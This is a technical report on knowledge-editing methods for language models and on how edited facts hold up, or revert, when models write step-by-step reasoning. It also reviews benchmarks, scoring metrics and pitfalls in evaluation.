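# How edited facts fare when language models reason step by step

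## What a knowledge edit is and why written reasoning tests it

Knowledge editing means changing one fact in a language model after its training has finished. Some of the facts a model learns from its training text are wrong from the start, and others go out of date. Retraining would correct them, but it is slow and expensive. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) puts the training of one model, LLaMA, at 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors and more than $2.4 million. Editing is much faster. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) timed one widely used method at about two and a half minutes for ten edits, excluding the time to compute some statistics once in advance.

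Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. An edit changes the object and keeps the other two. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) write this as replacing (h, r, t) with (h, r, t\*), for example by changing Barack Obama's birthplace from Hawaii to Kenya. Researchers often deliberately use false test edits like this one because a false object starts out with a low probability, so a model that produces it after the edit almost certainly got it from the edit.

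The running example in this report also uses a false fact. The edit replaces the original fact, the triple (Louvre, stands in, Paris), with the new fact (Louvre, stands in, Vienna). If the edit works, the model answers the direct question "In which city does the Louvre stand?" with "Vienna".

### How editors make the change

An editor is a method that carries out edits. The best-known family of editors, locate-then-edit, finds the weights that hold a fact and then changes them. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) scrambled the subject's name inside GPT-2 XL so that the model lost the fact. They then restored its internal states one at a time to see which of them brought the right answer back. The feed-forward modules in the middle layers mattered most, at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the subject's name.

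Their editor, ROME, treats one weight matrix W in such a module as a lookup table. The key is a vector k\* that represents the subject, and the value is a vector v\* that encodes the subject's properties. ROME searches for the v\* that makes the new object most probable after a prompt such as "The Louvre stands in the city of". It then replaces W with W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where C summarises the keys that Wikipedia text produces and Λ is proportional to the error v\* − Wk\*. The new matrix returns exactly v\* for the Louvre and changes the values for other keys as little as possible.

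*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends ROME from editing one fact at a time to editing thousands at once. MEMIT spreads each change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J) and solves a least-squares problem that balances error on the new facts against error on the old ones. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new object on 96.7% of the edited prompts.

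That weighing is a compromise, and the damage to old facts builds up with each batch of edits. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the compromise with a constraint. It collects the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia triples in a matrix K₀ and projects every weight change Δ with a matrix P for which ΔPK₀ = 0, so those keys still return their old values. After 2,000 sequential edits on LLaMA3 8B, the new object was more probable than the original in 98.9% of cases, against 65.7% with MEMIT. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) matched the main editing scores, but performance fell after around 5,000 edits and the method's advantage carried over unevenly to newer models.

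ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all aim to change the words that come immediately after a short prompt. ROME puts 2 to 10 tokens of random text before the prompt while it searches for v\*, to make the edit more robust, but a page of reasoning before the word "Vienna" is a very different context.

Plain fine-tuning trains the model on the new fact until the new object becomes probable, without a locating step. It tends to change other facts too. In the ROME experiments, fine-tuning one layer of GPT-J made the new object more probable than the original in every case, but the model then got nearly 90% of the prompts about neighbouring subjects wrong. LoRA is a lighter version that restricts training to a small low-rank addition to the weights. Other methods train a separate network to predict the weight change for each new fact.

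Side-memory editors leave the model's original weights unchanged and store edits separately. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) copies one feed-forward matrix, edits the copy, and sends each input through either the copy or the original, depending on how much their outputs differ for that input. GRACE keeps a codebook in which each entry pairs a stored internal state with a replacement for the layer's output. An entry applies only when a new input's internal state is within a set distance of the stored one, which makes GRACE's edits precise but narrow. After 1,000 edits to LLaMA-2-7B, the WISE team measured GRACE at 93% on the edited questions and 8% on paraphrases, compared with 77% and 72% for WISE.

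In-context editing puts the new fact into the prompt as text and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The original fact is still in the weights, so the prompt has to override it. The standard method, IKE, adds three kinds of demonstrations, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call copy, update and retain in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. If the edit places the Louvre in Vienna, a copy demonstration would state that the museum is in Vienna, an update demonstration would put the same fact in other words, and a retain demonstration would state a fact that must not change, such as the Prado being in Madrid.

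### The four usual scores

Four scores have become standard. Yao and colleagues set out the first three as the field then used them and added the fourth. With the Louvre edit, one question for each looks like this:

| Score | Question | Answer before the edit | Answer after a successful edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | In which city does the Louvre stand? | Paris | Vienna |
| Generalization | A tourist wants to visit the Louvre. Which city should she travel to? | Paris | Vienna |
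| Locality | In which city does the Prado stand? | Madrid | Madrid |
| Portability | Which river flows through the city where the Louvre stands? | The Seine | The Danube |

Reliability is the share of edited questions on which the model's most probable answer is the new object, and generalization is the same share on paraphrases of those questions. Locality compares the edited model's answers to unrelated questions with the answers it gave before the edit, so an answer that was wrong before should stay wrong. Portability is accuracy on questions whose answers follow from the new fact. In an example from the survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a model edited to name a new US president should also give the new president's party.

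The names and definitions vary a little from paper to paper. Papers often call reliability "efficacy" and locality "specificity". On CounterFact, the dataset of false facts introduced with ROME, an edit counts as effective if the new object is more probable than the original one, even if a third object is more probable than both.

An editing method can score high on the first three measures and much lower on the fourth. On GPT-J, Yao and colleagues found that ROME scored 99% for reliability on a standard question-answering set, but 51% on questions that needed one further step from the new fact. In-context editing with IKE scored only slightly higher on those questions, at 55%, even though the prompt contained the new fact.

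The river question is a multi-hop question, one that requires joining two or more facts in sequence. Its first hop, from the Louvre to Vienna, uses the edited fact, and its second goes from Vienna to the Danube. The edited fact can also come last, as in "In which city does the *Mona Lisa* hang?", where the model must first get from the painting to the Louvre. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores the two arrangements separately.

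### Traces and reasoning models

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and appends it. Each token it writes therefore becomes part of its input for later tokens.

In step-by-step prompting, the user asks an ordinary model to work through the problem before answering, or shows it a worked example, and the model writes out intermediate steps. These steps are called the trace, or chain of thought. A direct answer is one with no written reasoning before it. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write a trace before every answer without being asked, because their developers trained them to, largely by reinforcement learning. These traces are often long and go back to check and revise earlier steps.

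*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) puts the arrangement into a formula, g(h(e, q)). The function h turns the edited fact e and the question q into a chain of reasoning, and g turns that chain into an answer. On this picture the edit reaches the answer only through what the trace contains. (Real models are looser than that, since the edited weights are also at work while the model writes the answer itself.)

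Most editing methods were developed when models usually answered directly. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) reviews how twelve of them were tested. None had been tested on a reasoning model. Only one test let the model write its answer freely; the rest used teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer as it goes along.

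### Why the trace might help, and why it might hurt

Suppose a model has taken the Louvre edit and answers "Vienna" to the direct question. Asked about the river, with room to reason, it might write this:

> The question asks which river flows through the city where the Louvre stands. The Louvre is in Vienna. But the Louvre was a palace of the French kings, on the Seine in Paris. So the city is Paris, and the river is the Seine.

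Reversion is the return of the original fact after an edit. Here it happens through premise rejection, in which the model writes the new fact in its trace and then rejects it as false in the next sentence. A trace can also revert by starting from Paris without mentioning Vienna.

There is good reason to think this should be rare and that writing out the steps should help an edit. To answer the river question directly, the model has to get from the Louvre to Vienna and from Vienna to the Danube internally. Once a trace states "The Louvre is in Vienna", later steps can use that text, and only an ordinary question about Vienna, which the edit never touched, remains. A trace may help even more with the *Mona Lisa* question, which never names the Louvre. ROME ties its change to the last token of the subject's name, and a trace that works out where the painting hangs will include that name. Early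 evidence supports this argument. *MQuAKE* (2023), a benchmark of multi-hop questions for edited models, found that chain-of-thought prompting substantially raised multi-hop accuracy in a test with real-world edits to GPT-J. The paper's explanation was that the models struggled to use the new facts internally and did much better once they recalled them explicitly.

The opposite argument is that reasoning can lead the model back to the original fact, because the edit leaves related knowledge unchanged. The model still associates the Louvre with French kings and the Seine, which both point to Paris. Even the same fact in reverse may survive. Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits work in one direction, so the weights can hold both "the Louvre stands in Vienna" and "the great museum of Paris is the Louvre". These memories have little opportunity to surface in a direct answer, but they can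 surface at every step of a reasoning trace. *ThinkEval* (2025) illustrates this with an edit that moves Harry Potter from Hogwarts to another school, Ilvermorny. When asked who his schoolmates were, the model names Ron Weasley; when asked for Ron's house, it names Gryffindor; and when asked which school Gryffindor belongs to, it answers Hogwarts. In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about reasoning models that take images as well as text. When the picture contradicts the edit, every further step is another chance for the model to follow the picture instead of the edit.

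Those chances could add up quickly. If each step of a trace had, to invent a figure, a 2% chance of bringing Paris back, independently of the others, a trace of 50 steps would do so at least once about 64% of the time. But the steps are not independent, because each one depends on those before it, and the two expectations differ over the effect of this dependence. The hopeful one assumes that a written "Vienna" will determine what follows. The other assumes that the weights keep producing "Paris" regardless, and that a single written "Paris" can then determine what follows just as well.

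Which of these prevails, and for which editors and models? When an edit holds in direct answers but fails under written reasoning, how can someone detect the failure, find its cause and repair it?

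## Choosing questions on which the original fact could return

A question can show whether a model has reverted to the original fact only if the model knew that fact before the edit and the original and new facts lead to different answers. If an edit moves the Louvre from Paris to Vienna, asking which continent the Louvre is on doesn't help, because both cities are in Europe. Asking which river flows through the Louvre's city works, provided the model knows that the Seine flows through Paris and the Danube through Vienna.

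### Checking that the model knew the original fact

A model cannot return to a fact it never held, so testing starts with the unedited model. The tester repeatedly asks it the question that the edit will target, lets it write freely, and counts how often it answers "Paris". A single correct answer could be a lucky guess, because a model usually picks its tokens partly at random. Five correct answers out of five are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that gets the question right only 55% of the time. Twenty out of twenty raise that lower bound to 86%. The sampling settings should match those of the later test. The tester should also record the exact count rather than just a pass or fail, because 6 "Paris" answers in 20 from the edited model are a large drop if the unedited model gave 20, but almost no change if it gave 7.

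This check is still needed with published benchmarks, because their makers tested the facts on other models. *MQuAKE* kept only chains of facts that GPT-J could recall when its prompt included eight worked examples. In the same study, Vicuna-7B could not recall all the facts in many of these chains. KnowGIC, the benchmark that accompanies *ThinkEval*, uses facts drawn from Llama3-8B. Qwen2.5-7B answered only 81% of KnowGIC's questions correctly before any edit. If its errors were independent, it would answer every step correctly in only about 35% of the five-step chains.

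A wrong answer can also come from the wording of the question. *ThinkEval* therefore retried some of Qwen's failures in several forms. Qwen named Blake Shelton as Nicole Richie's spouse and Ashlee Simpson as Joel Madden's, but correctly answered "yes" when asked whether Madden and Richie were married to each other. That "yes" is weak evidence of knowledge, since the question supplied both names. Open questions in several wordings are a better check, because the model has to supply the object itself.

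Every other fact that a question depends on needs the same treatment. If the model does not know that the Danube flows through Vienna, a wrong answer to the river question is not evidence about the edit. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* separates these failures by scoring GPT-J on the edited hop, the unedited hop and the whole question. It uses 240 two-hop questions with the edit in the first hop and 359 with the edit in the second. If the model gets both hops right but the whole question wrong, it has the facts but has failed to combine them.

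### The edited question, answered with reasoning

The simplest test repeats the edited question and asks the model to reason before it answers. The question has a clear right answer, such as Vienna after the Louvre edit. The tester can also compare the model's answer after reasoning with its direct answer to the same question, so that any difference comes from the written reasoning.

For that comparison, the direct answers must also be freely generated. The usual efficacy score only compares two probabilities, and it can make an edit look much more successful than it is in the model's written answers. In the *ThinkEval* experiments, AlphaEdit scored 0.958 for efficacy on Llama3-8B, but in sampled answers to plain questions about the edited facts, the original objects still appeared at about 41% of their earlier rate. A tester who compared the efficacy score with answers given after reasoning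 would blame the reasoning for a failure that already occurs in direct answers.

This test may give the original fact too little opportunity to return, because a model can write "The Louvre is in Vienna" and stop. Some added context makes the test harder: "A visitor leaves the Louvre and walks down to the river. Which city is she in?" The expected answer is still Vienna, but the mention of a river may lead the model to recall the Seine and answer Paris.

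### Multi-hop questions

Multi-hop questions make the model use the edited fact as a step toward the answer. *MQuAKE*, the standard source of these questions, built them from Wikidata, a large public database that stores facts as triples. It used 37 common relations and the most common entities to link facts into chains of two to four, then replaced one or more facts in each chain and worked out the new final answer. GPT-3.5 wrote three wordings of the question for each chain.

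One of the chains begins with the film *WALL-E*, created by Andrew Stanton. Stanton's employer is Pixar, which has its headquarters in Emeryville. The edits make James Watt the creator of *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. The question asks for the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters, so the edits change the answer from Emeryville to Beijing. This design is helpful for studying reversion because different errors lead to different wrong answers. "Emeryville" suggests that the model reverted to the original creator, while "Glasgow" suggests that it accepted Watt but then failed to apply the second edit.

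The usual scoring is lenient because a model passes a case if it answers any one of the three wordings of the question correctly. A model with an independent 50% chance of failing each wording would pass 87.5% of cases. A test of whether an edit holds should score each wording separately.

The dataset also contains errors, and some of them look exactly like reversion. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that in the commonly used subset of 3,000 cases, one case may change a fact that another assumes is unchanged. When all the edits are applied at once, these conflicts invalidate the stated answers of 998 cases. A fuller audit by Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, found the same 998 cases and showed that fewer edits affect fewer cases, with 265 affected at 1,000 edits and 14 at 100.

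Interference is much worse when researchers also test the unedited cases to see whether the edits have damaged other knowledge. For example, one case makes the actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen, while the stated answer to another depends on his real citizenship. Zhong and colleagues found that editing only 100 cases contradicted the stated answers of 2,013 others. A model that applied every edit perfectly would lose marks on all of them.

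Making one case's edits at a time and then restoring the model avoids most of this, but incomplete questions remain a problem. In 672 of the 3,000 cases, all three wordings of the question leave out part of the chain. For example, one chain runs from the theologian Albert Mohler to his employer and then to the employer's religion, but the questions ask only for Mohler's religion. If an edit gives him a new employer, a model can use the edited fact and still correctly give the original answer, which the scorer would wrongly record as a reversion.

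The corrected versions of *MQuAKE* fix different problems. The original team's second version of the 3,000-case set removes the interference between edited cases but, according to Zhong and colleagues, keeps the incomplete questions. The remastered version rewrites all the questions. For methods that store edits outside the model, it also hides any stored edit that conflicts with the case being tested. Edits written into the model's weights can't be hidden, so the remastered version has a separate subset, labelled 6334, for methods that change the weights.

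These corrections can change results a lot. With 1,000 edits on Vicuna-7B, GWalk, a method by Zhong and colleagues that looks up edits in a stored graph, rose from 36.07% on the original data to 57.37% on the remastered data. MeLLo, an older and weaker method, rose only from 14.4% to 14.63%. Bad labels lower scores most for the methods that follow the edits best, so older scores probably understate the gaps between methods.

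### Chains that lead back to the original fact

A multi-hop question tests whether the model can reason forwards from Vienna. A tester can also ask questions that lead back to Paris. For the Louvre, these could be which river runs beside the museum, and then which capital city stands on the Seine. Neither question mentions the edited fact, and the model can reach Paris through two facts that were not edited.

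*ThinkEval* is a method for finding such routes. It starts with one triple, such as (Harry Potter, school, Hogwarts), and has the unedited model turn it into a question. If the model's answer contains the expected object, the method asks the question again and tells the model to reason step by step. The reasoning trace includes other facts, such as Harry being in Gryffindor. The method splits the trace into single statements, which the model converts into new triples. People remove false or irrelevant triples and add obvious ones that the model missed. The method then repeats these steps for each new triple.

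The triples form a graph, with entities as points and relations as arrows. Every path from the edited subject to the original object becomes a chain of questions, up to five steps long. In one run, the first round produced 5 triples and one path, and by the fifth round there were 83 triples and 133 paths. That run took about 15 minutes, including four or five minutes of human checking.

KnowGIC contains 1,406 of these chains: 24 with one step, 108 with two, 227 with three, 428 with four and 619 with five. Since a one-step chain is the direct question, the whole benchmark appears to rest on 24 edits. Harry Potter's school accounts for 100 of the chains. The benchmark therefore tests many connections around a few facts, and its results are weaker evidence about facts in general.

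The method has a strict standard for success, called deep editing. An editor has deep-edited a fact up to n steps if nobody can deduce the original from the model's remaining knowledge in n steps or fewer. Formally, the original triple (v₁, r, v₂) must not be in Ω(G′), the deductive closure of the edited graph G′. This closure contains every relation that the graph states or that a path through it implies.

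Indirect Fact Recovery, or IFR, measures how far a model falls short of this. For question j in chain i, let pᵢⱼ be the probability that the unedited model's response contains the original answer to that question, and let p′ᵢⱼ be the same probability after the edit. The team estimated these from five responses per question. Multiplying along a chain of nᵢ questions gives Rᵢ = pᵢ₁ × … × pᵢₙ before the edit and R′ᵢ after it. The score is a weighted average of the ratios:

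IFR = [Σᵢ (R′ᵢ / Rᵢ) / √nᵢ] / [Σᵢ 1 / √nᵢ]

The score excludes chains with Rᵢ = 0 because the model could not complete them before the edit. A score of 0 means no chain still leads back to the original fact, and a score of 1 means the chains work as well as they did before the edit.

The paper illustrates the calculation with invented probabilities for Harry's move to Ilvermorny:

| Question | Original answer | Before the edit | After the edit |
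|---|---|---|---|
| Who were Harry Potter's schoolmates? | Ron Weasley | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Which house is Ron Weasley in? | Gryffindor | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Which school does Gryffindor belong to? | Hogwarts | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The product is 0.69 before the edit and 0.48 after it, so the chain keeps about 70% of its strength. With a single chain the √3 cancels out, and the weights matter only when there are chains of different lengths. If a one-step chain had a ratio of 0.2 and a four-step chain had a ratio of 0.8, their weights would be 1 and 0.5, and the IFR would be 0.4 instead of the plain average of 0.5.

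The team made this edit with AlphaEdit on Llama3-8B. Efficacy, the standard score, was a perfect 1.000, but 80 of the 100 chains stayed active, which seems to mean that each step still produced its original answer at least once in five responses. That is a low bar. IFR was 0.200 for the direct question, 0.814 for two-step chains, 0.736 for three steps, 0.484 for four and 0.402 for five. The paper reports an overall IFR of 0.780 and describes the leak as affecting over 80% of samples, but applying the formula's own weights to these five scores gives about 0.63. By either figure, most of the old route to Hogwarts survived the edit.

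The main experiment covered five editors on three models. Besides AlphaEdit, MEMIT and ROME it included RECT and PRUNE, which both restrain the weight change to protect the model's other abilities. A second score, Preservation, averages p′/p over the facts in the graph that are not about the edited subject, such as Gryffindor belonging to Hogwarts. A good editor would have a low IFR and a high Preservation. Each cell gives IFR first and Preservation second:

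| Editor | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.509 / 0.890 | 0.496 / 0.869 | 0.461 / 0.663 |
| MEMIT | 0.550 / 0.857 | 0.577 / 0.859 | 0.484 / 0.683 |
| RECT | 0.487 / 0.823 | 0.569 / 0.851 | 0.516 / 0.689 |
| PRUNE | 0.187 / 0.696 | 0.514 / 0.765 | 0.211 / 0.587 |
| ROME | 0.134 / 0.685 | 0.332 / 0.669 | 0.196 / 0.500 |

No editor did well on both IFR and Preservation. ROME looks best on IFR, but it also lost a third or more of the surrounding knowledge. A chain also breaks when the model loses one of the other facts in it, such as who Ron Weasley is, so IFR is hard to interpret without Preservation. The problem is worse for long chains because the strengths of the links multiply. If an edit left each link at 90% of its former strength, a five-step chain would drop to 59% without any sensible revision. This probably explains why ROME's IFR on Llama3-8B was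 only 0.060 at five steps, and why AlphaEdit's rose to 0.641 at three steps and then fell to 0.351 at five.

The problem persisted with IKE, the in-context method, which leaves the weights unchanged. Its IFR was 0.756 on Llama3-8B, 0.542 on GPT2-XL and 0.247 on Qwen2.5-7B.

The scores also depend on the choice of chains and wording. When the team repeated the test on 100 chains with three paraphrases of each question, ROME and PRUNE still generally had the lowest IFR and Preservation, but RECT on Llama3-8B went from 0.487 to 0.894. The broad trade-off appears to hold, but small differences between editors should carry little weight.

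A larger limitation for judging an edit under reasoning is that the tester chooses each link in a chain and sends it as a separate prompt. The tester asks about Ron's house whether or not the model has just named Ron. IFR therefore shows that a route back to the original fact exists, but not how often a model would take it in its own reasoning. A model with a high IFR might never mention Gryffindor when someone asks where Harry studied. The chains are most useful as a source of test questions. A tester can find the chains that survive an edit, write a single question that prompts the model to recall their facts, such as "Harry Potter shared a dormitory with Ron Weasley. Which school did he attend?", and let the model reason freely.

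### Which answer counts as right

If the model answers "Hogwarts" to that last question, the edit may not have failed. If the edit changed only Harry's school, the model still has the facts that Harry was in Gryffindor and that Gryffindor is a house at Hogwarts, which together imply that he went to Hogwarts. A trace that reaches this conclusion follows validly from facts the edit left in place, yet it counts as a leak under IFR. The definition of deep editing requires that the old conclusion no longer follow, but it doesn't specify which premise should be dropped.

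Philosophers have long studied this problem as belief revision, which asks how a rational agent should change its other beliefs after accepting a new one. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that model editing faces the same difficulties and has not solved them. A classical answer is to give up the beliefs that explain and inform the least, but there is no agreed way to identify them. In one of their examples, an agent learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the new fact does not settle which. The Louvre edit is just as ambiguous, because someone could have moved the collection to Vienna or the French kings could have built their palace there. Which river runs beside the museum depends on which of these happened.

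Hase and colleagues make two other points that bear on premise rejection. The first is that the right conclusion depends on what the model believed beforehand, which no earlier work on editing that they knew of had taken into account. The second is that an edit comes without a source or a reason. A person told without explanation that the Space Needle is in London would doubt it, and developers sometimes want a model to doubt too, as when a user insists on something false. Whether premise rejection is a fault therefore depends on who is making the change. It is a fault if the model's owner made the edit deliberately, but it may be what the owner wants if the new fact is an unsupported claim in a stranger's prompt.

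This objection is strong against treating every recovered fact as an error, but weaker when the edit is meant to remove information. *ThinkEval* draws on research into making models forget, and gives privacy as one of its uses. If an edit is meant to hide where someone lives, any reasoning that recovers the address does harm, even if it is valid. IFR therefore suits removal better than updates, where some of the surrounding facts should stay the same.

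For updates, the tester can settle the intended consequences before running the model, by writing down what the edit is supposed to mean. The Harry Potter edit has at least two reasonable readings:

| Question | Only Harry changes schools | The whole story moves to Ilvermorny |
|---|---|---|
| Which school did Harry attend? | Ilvermorny | Ilvermorny |
| Was Ron Weasley his schoolmate? | No | Yes |
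| Which house is Ron in? | Gryffindor | Gryffindor |
| Which school does Gryffindor belong to? | Hogwarts | Ilvermorny |

"Gryffindor belongs to Hogwarts" is correct if only Harry moves, but a reversion on the other reading. Preservation implicitly favours the first reading, because it penalises changes to facts about Gryffindor and exempts facts about Harry. Once the tester has picked a reading, the answer to each question should change, should stay the same, or is left open by the edit. Open questions should not count towards the score. The direct question has the same answer on both readings, so it is a good basis for the main verdict, and the other questions can be used to explain what went wrong.

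Hase and colleagues fixed the consequences mathematically. They built an artificial world from Wikidata entities, with dependencies that they defined by hand. A person's place of education, for instance, affects their likely occupation. They then trained a small language model, with 83 million parameters, on sentences about this world, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences to serve as the ideal reasoner. To find the probability that a person s has occupation o, it sums over every possible school u:

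p(o | s) = Σᵤ p(o | u) × p(u | s)

Here p(u | s) is the probability that the person attended school u, and p(o | u) is how common the occupation is among people from that school. An edit counts as many new observations, up to 1,000, that the person attended a different school. This changes p(u | s), and the formula then gives the exact probability each occupation should have.

The team edited the language model with a rank-one LoRA update, and it learned the edited sentences perfectly. They then tested it on related questions whose most likely answer should have changed because of the edit. The model agreed with the Bayesian answer on 97% of these questions before the edit and 1% afterwards. In one case, changing a woman's university should have changed her most likely occupation from "Hollywood producer" to "politician", but the model did not make that change. The Bayesian standard was set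 beforehand, so disagreement about what the edit meant cannot explain the failure. But the model was tiny and wrote no reasoning, so the result does not show what a large model would do if it could reason through the consequences step by step.

It is easier to determine what follows from an edit when the edit reflects a real change in the world. When a country gets a new head of government, for example, the new leader's spouse and party are matters of record, so no one has to imagine an alternative history. *MQuAKE* includes 1,868 cases built on real changes. These changes date from 2023 or earlier, so a model trained since then has probably already learned the new facts. For such a model, the tester needs changes that happened after its training data ended, and should ask the unedited model about both the original fact and the new one.

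## Running the model and scoring its trace

Most published editing scores come from teacher forcing, which puts the correct answer in the model's input. At each position, the scoring program checks only whether the model's most probable next token matches the answer's next token. For the Louvre edit, the input would be "In which city does the Louvre stand? Vienna". The model generates no text, so there is no trace in which Paris could reappear. Teacher forcing also helps the model with longer answers. If the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model would have started with another name, the program still supplies "Horacio" and the model only has to continue.

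### How much teacher forcing hides

Huang and colleagues compared teacher-forced accuracy with Grounded Success on 200 edits with six editors. Grounded Success scores freely written output and requires both the right answer and a trace that bases the answer on the edit. On Vision-R1, a reasoning model that takes images, the gap between the two scores ran from 5.5 points for IKE, when the picture was compatible with the edit, to 99 points for WISE, when the picture contradicted it. On LLaVA-1.5, a standard model, the gap stayed under 23 points. In one case, the edited fact was that a picture of a Mexican university library showed Brasenose College, Oxford. Teacher forcing gave a near-perfect score, but in free generation Vision-R1 identified the library and rejected the edit in its trace.

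The 99 points don't isolate the effect of reasoning on an edit, because the score becomes stricter at the same time as the model starts writing freely. Several editors also broke the format of Vision-R1's output, and LLaVA-1.5 writes no separate trace that could fail the stricter test.

Free generation lowers scores even when nobody asks for reasoning. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, built a set of edits called QAEdit from ordinary question-answering datasets and scored the same edits in both ways. Averaged over three models and up to six editors, reliability fell from 95.6% to 38.9%. They then changed one part of the test at a time, using 3,000 of the edits on Llama-3-8B. Each row below keeps the changes of the rows above it, and the figures are percentages of edits that succeeded:

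| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, teacher forcing | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Task instructions added to the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Free generation, cut at the correct answer's length | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| A judge model instead of token matching | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| The output runs to a natural stopping point | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

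For every editor except GRACE, the last change lowered the success rate the most. The edited models often gave the right answer but then kept writing, and repeated themselves or made errors. For example, when asked when April Fools' Day ends, one wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which counts as correct if the scorer cuts it off after "April 1st". A trace gives the model far more room to keep writing after the answer. All these figures come from single edits, each made to a fresh copy of the model. After 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate was about 10%.

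### Setting up the run

Comparing direct answers with reasoned ones requires a way to turn the trace on and off. With an ordinary model, the tester can ask for the answer alone in one prompt and add "Let's think step by step" in the other. Some reasoning models have a switch that turns the trace off. With others, the tester can sometimes insert an empty trace so that the model goes straight to its answer. Some of these direct answers are worth reading, because a model may do its reasoning there instead.

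Published comparisons don't always isolate reasoning in this way. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced TRACK, a benchmark of multi-step questions whose answers need facts the model lacks or has wrong. They ran Qwen-3 with and without its long thinking, but both prompts included a worked example with numbered steps, so they were comparing a long trace with a short one. They also compared GPT-4.1-mini with o4-mini, treating these separate models as non-thinking and thinking versions of the same model.

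The prompt must not hint at the edit. The TRACK prompt includes an instruction for models to update their knowledge when the user supplies conflicting facts. That is reasonable for in-context editing, but in a test of edited weights, a similar instruction would help the edit succeed.

The token limit has to leave room for the longest traces. Feng and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens. If many traces hit the limit, the tester should raise it and rerun them. The tester should also check the stopping rules. The free-generation runs by Yang and colleagues could end at a full stop or a line break, which suits short answers but would cut a trace off after its first sentence.

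Yang and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, so each question has one fixed output. Feng and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so the model sometimes picked less probable tokens. The best setting is the one the model will run with in actual use. Sampling several answers per question shows how often the original fact returns, but five answers about one edit are still evidence about only that edit, so the tester should average them within each edit before combining results across edits.

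The rule for combining answers also affects the score. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts an edit as self-contradictory if any one of its answers contradicts itself. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of contradicting itself, this rule would flag about 40% of edits tested with ten prompts.

The simplest way to score the output is to search it for the new object, but this works badly on long text. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) show GPT-J completing "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" with an account of his time in the Italian Parliament. Two sentences later the text mentions that he was born in Rome, and the search counts "Rome" as a correct answer. When they rated 200 examples by hand, they found more of these false matches as the text grew longer, even though they generated only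 64 tokens. If an edit moved the Louvre to Vienna, the same search would also count a trace that says "the Louvre is not in Vienna" as correct.

The scoring method can change how editors rank. In tests by Pohl and colleagues on CounterFact with GPT-J, MEMIT ranked first of four editors, at 86.6%, when they compared the probabilities of the new and original objects, but third, at 46.2%, when they searched the generated text.

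Recent work mostly uses another language model as the judge. Its prompt needs to include the question, the new fact, the original fact, any other facts the answer depends on, and accepted alternative names. It also needs an instruction to ignore facts from the judge's training, like the one in the prompt by Li and colleagues. Without it, the judge may mark "Vienna" wrong because the real Louvre is in Paris. The prompt should not identify the editor that produced the output. Two separate calls work best, one to score only the final answer and one to score the whole trace.

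### What the trace-level scores measure

Suppose a question depends on facts k₁ to kₙ, one of which is the new fact, and the model writes a trace R and a final answer. The published scores are then:

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Answer Pass | The final answer is equivalent to the correct one |
| Grounded Success | The final answer matches the edit, and R explicitly bases it on the new fact |
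| Hop-wise accuracy | The share of hops at which the model states the correct fact |
| Full Knowledge Entailment | R entails every one of k₁ to kₙ |
| Holistic Pass | Answer Pass and Full Knowledge Entailment both hold |
| Format Rate | The share of outputs with a complete trace and answer inside the expected tags |
| Self-Refutation Rate | The share of edits for which the model asserts the new fact, explicitly negates it and does not return to it |

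Answer Pass counts a right answer as correct even if the model reached it through wrong reasoning. Feng and colleagues give the example of a model asked where the current president's spouse was born. The model may name a former president instead and still answer correctly if the two presidents' spouses were born in the same place. Such cases may be common. On their Wikidata questions, Llama-3.2 11B answered 34.0% correctly with the missing facts in its prompt, but only 13.2% of its traces entailed all the facts.

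Grounded Success would fail a trace that names the wrong president if the edit concerned the president, because the trace has to use the new fact. It does not check the other hops. A trace could place the Louvre in Vienna, make a mistake about the river and still end on the right answer. Full Knowledge Entailment would catch that mistake, and Holistic Pass also requires the final answer to be right. All three can also fail a trace only because it is brief. If the model writes "This is a simple question" and answers "Vienna", the edit has worked, but the trace never states the new fact.

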